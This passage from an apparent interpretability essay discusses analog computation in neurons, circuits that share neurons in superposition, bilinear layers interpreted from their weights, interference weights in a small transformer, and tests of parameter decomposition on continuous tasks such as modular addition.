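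Every neuron can therefore contribute to a yes-or-no computation, so the involvement of many neurons isn't enough to show that a computation is analog. Varying the input in small steps would be more informative. In an analog computation, the neurons should have different tuning curves, and their sum should have a shape that none of them has alone. Later layers should also use intermediate values. For example, slightly changing Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count can change whether the next word fits, whereas an AND has no intermediate values for later layers to use.

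### Rotations that share neurons

Continuous values also make it harder for circuits to share neurons. Imagine many small circuits inside one large network, each of which rotates its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle if a switch α is 1 and outputs zero if α is 0. If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector, of length at most 1, two rules are enough:

- new coordinate = ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α
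- new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

The new coordinate equals r when α is 1, and it equals 0 when α is 0. The second rule removes noise from the switch by turning any value below 0.25 into exactly 0 and any value above 0.75 into exactly 1.

The large network copies each neuron of a small circuit onto, say, six of its own and takes their average. It saves neurons by letting different circuits share some of these six. If another active circuit interferes with one of them, it can shift the average by about a sixth. In the switch, the next layer removes this error, but in the vector it can turn the angle by 9.5 degrees, and no later layer can correct it because every angle is a valid value. Six independent errors of that size typically add up to 23 degrees.

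Adding more circuits eventually breaks the switches too. Once noise lifts an inactive switch above 0.25, its circuit starts to produce activations, which can push other switches over the threshold. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of problems, computing m outputs with features in superposition takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, whereas a network can store m features in about log m dimensions.

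A continuous input can pass through one of many small circuits in a shared network without any error when only that circuit is active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe a design by Gibson that does this.

### Bilinear layers

Without its SiLU, a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, (w·x)(v·x). A layer of such neurons is called bilinear, and its weights give an exact formula for the whole group of neurons. Pearce and colleagues argued in 2024 that these layers make it possible to interpret a network from its weights.

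Suppose an output adds up the neurons with weights cᵢ. It then equals

xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σ cᵢ(wᵢvᵢᵀ + vᵢwᵢᵀ)

The matrix Q determines this output for every possible input. Its eigenvectors split the output into a weighted sum of squares, one for each eigenvector's direction, and the weights can be positive or negative.

To see what this does for a population code, let neuron i compute cos²(θ − φᵢ) and contribute to the output with weight cos 2φᵢ. For n evenly spaced neurons, where n is at least five, Q has n/4 and −n/4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The output is

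(n/4)(cos² θ − sin² θ) = (n/4) cos 2θ

Eight neurons give 2 cos 2θ and eight hundred give 200 cos 2θ. Rotating all the preferred angles by the same amount doesn't change Q. The method thus replaces the list of interchangeable neurons with the function they compute, without a dictionary or sample text.

Gromov's squaring neurons for modular addition are a special case in which w and v are equal. But the formula is inexact for most language models because they keep the SiLU. Someone also has to recognise that the two eigenvectors correspond to cos θ and sin θ.

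### Weights that interfere with one another

Reading weights across several layers is harder because the layers communicate through the residual stream. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to get a direct weight between every pair of tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Some are interference weights, which have no effect or do harm and exist only because so many connections share so few dimensions.

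The study measures each weight's effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, so tens of millions remain to be explained.

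A large weight can also be misleading when another path cancels its effect. One feature responded to line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two contributions added up to a nearly constant amount.

According to the study, the model would probably look simpler if it were described in better units, since the same computation can need many weights in one description and few in another. Curves may account for some of the remaining complexity, as the "complexity tax" on Haiku's boundary heads suggests, but the study didn't test how much.

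### Continuous tasks

Braun and colleagues tested their decomposition on smooth functions. They built a network by hand to compute four functions of a number x between 0 and 5, each a sum of a sine and a cosine. Ten ReLU neurons approximated each function with straight segments, and each function had its own switch to turn it on. The best of many runs put most of each function's weights into its own component, but some weights ended up in the wrong component, and small changes to the settings ruined the result.

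This was an easy case because each function had its own neurons and its own switch. Even a perfect result would only have grouped the ten ramps, and someone would still have had to notice that together they form a trigonometric function.

Modular addition would be harder to decompose. Yip and colleagues' main network uses four frequencies, so eight rank-one pieces, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, should account for most of the MLP layer's input matrix. But parameter decomposition separates pieces by which inputs the network uses them on, and this network uses all four frequencies on almost every input. Eight mixtures of the waves could add up to the same matrix and be active just as often. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't separate the parts of a network that uses all of them on every input. If the method did find the eight pieces, they would show what the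 neurons take as input, but we would still need the quadrature argument to explain how ReLU doubles the angle.

None of the tests described here covers modular addition, character counting or ordinary arithmetic. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their 50-neuron network to test parameter decomposition. The switched rotations would be another useful test, because different inputs need different circuits and each circuit handles a continuous quantity.

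Researchers could use the targeted method on addition prompts in a language model. The addition module in Llama 3.1 8B would make a good target, since Feucht and colleagues have already identified 28 of its neurons, but that model is about a hundred times larger than the largest one Vigouroux and Sharkey have decomposed. They also warn that when a network has several redundant mechanisms for one task, the decomposition may recover only some of them, which could be a problem for large populations of neurons.
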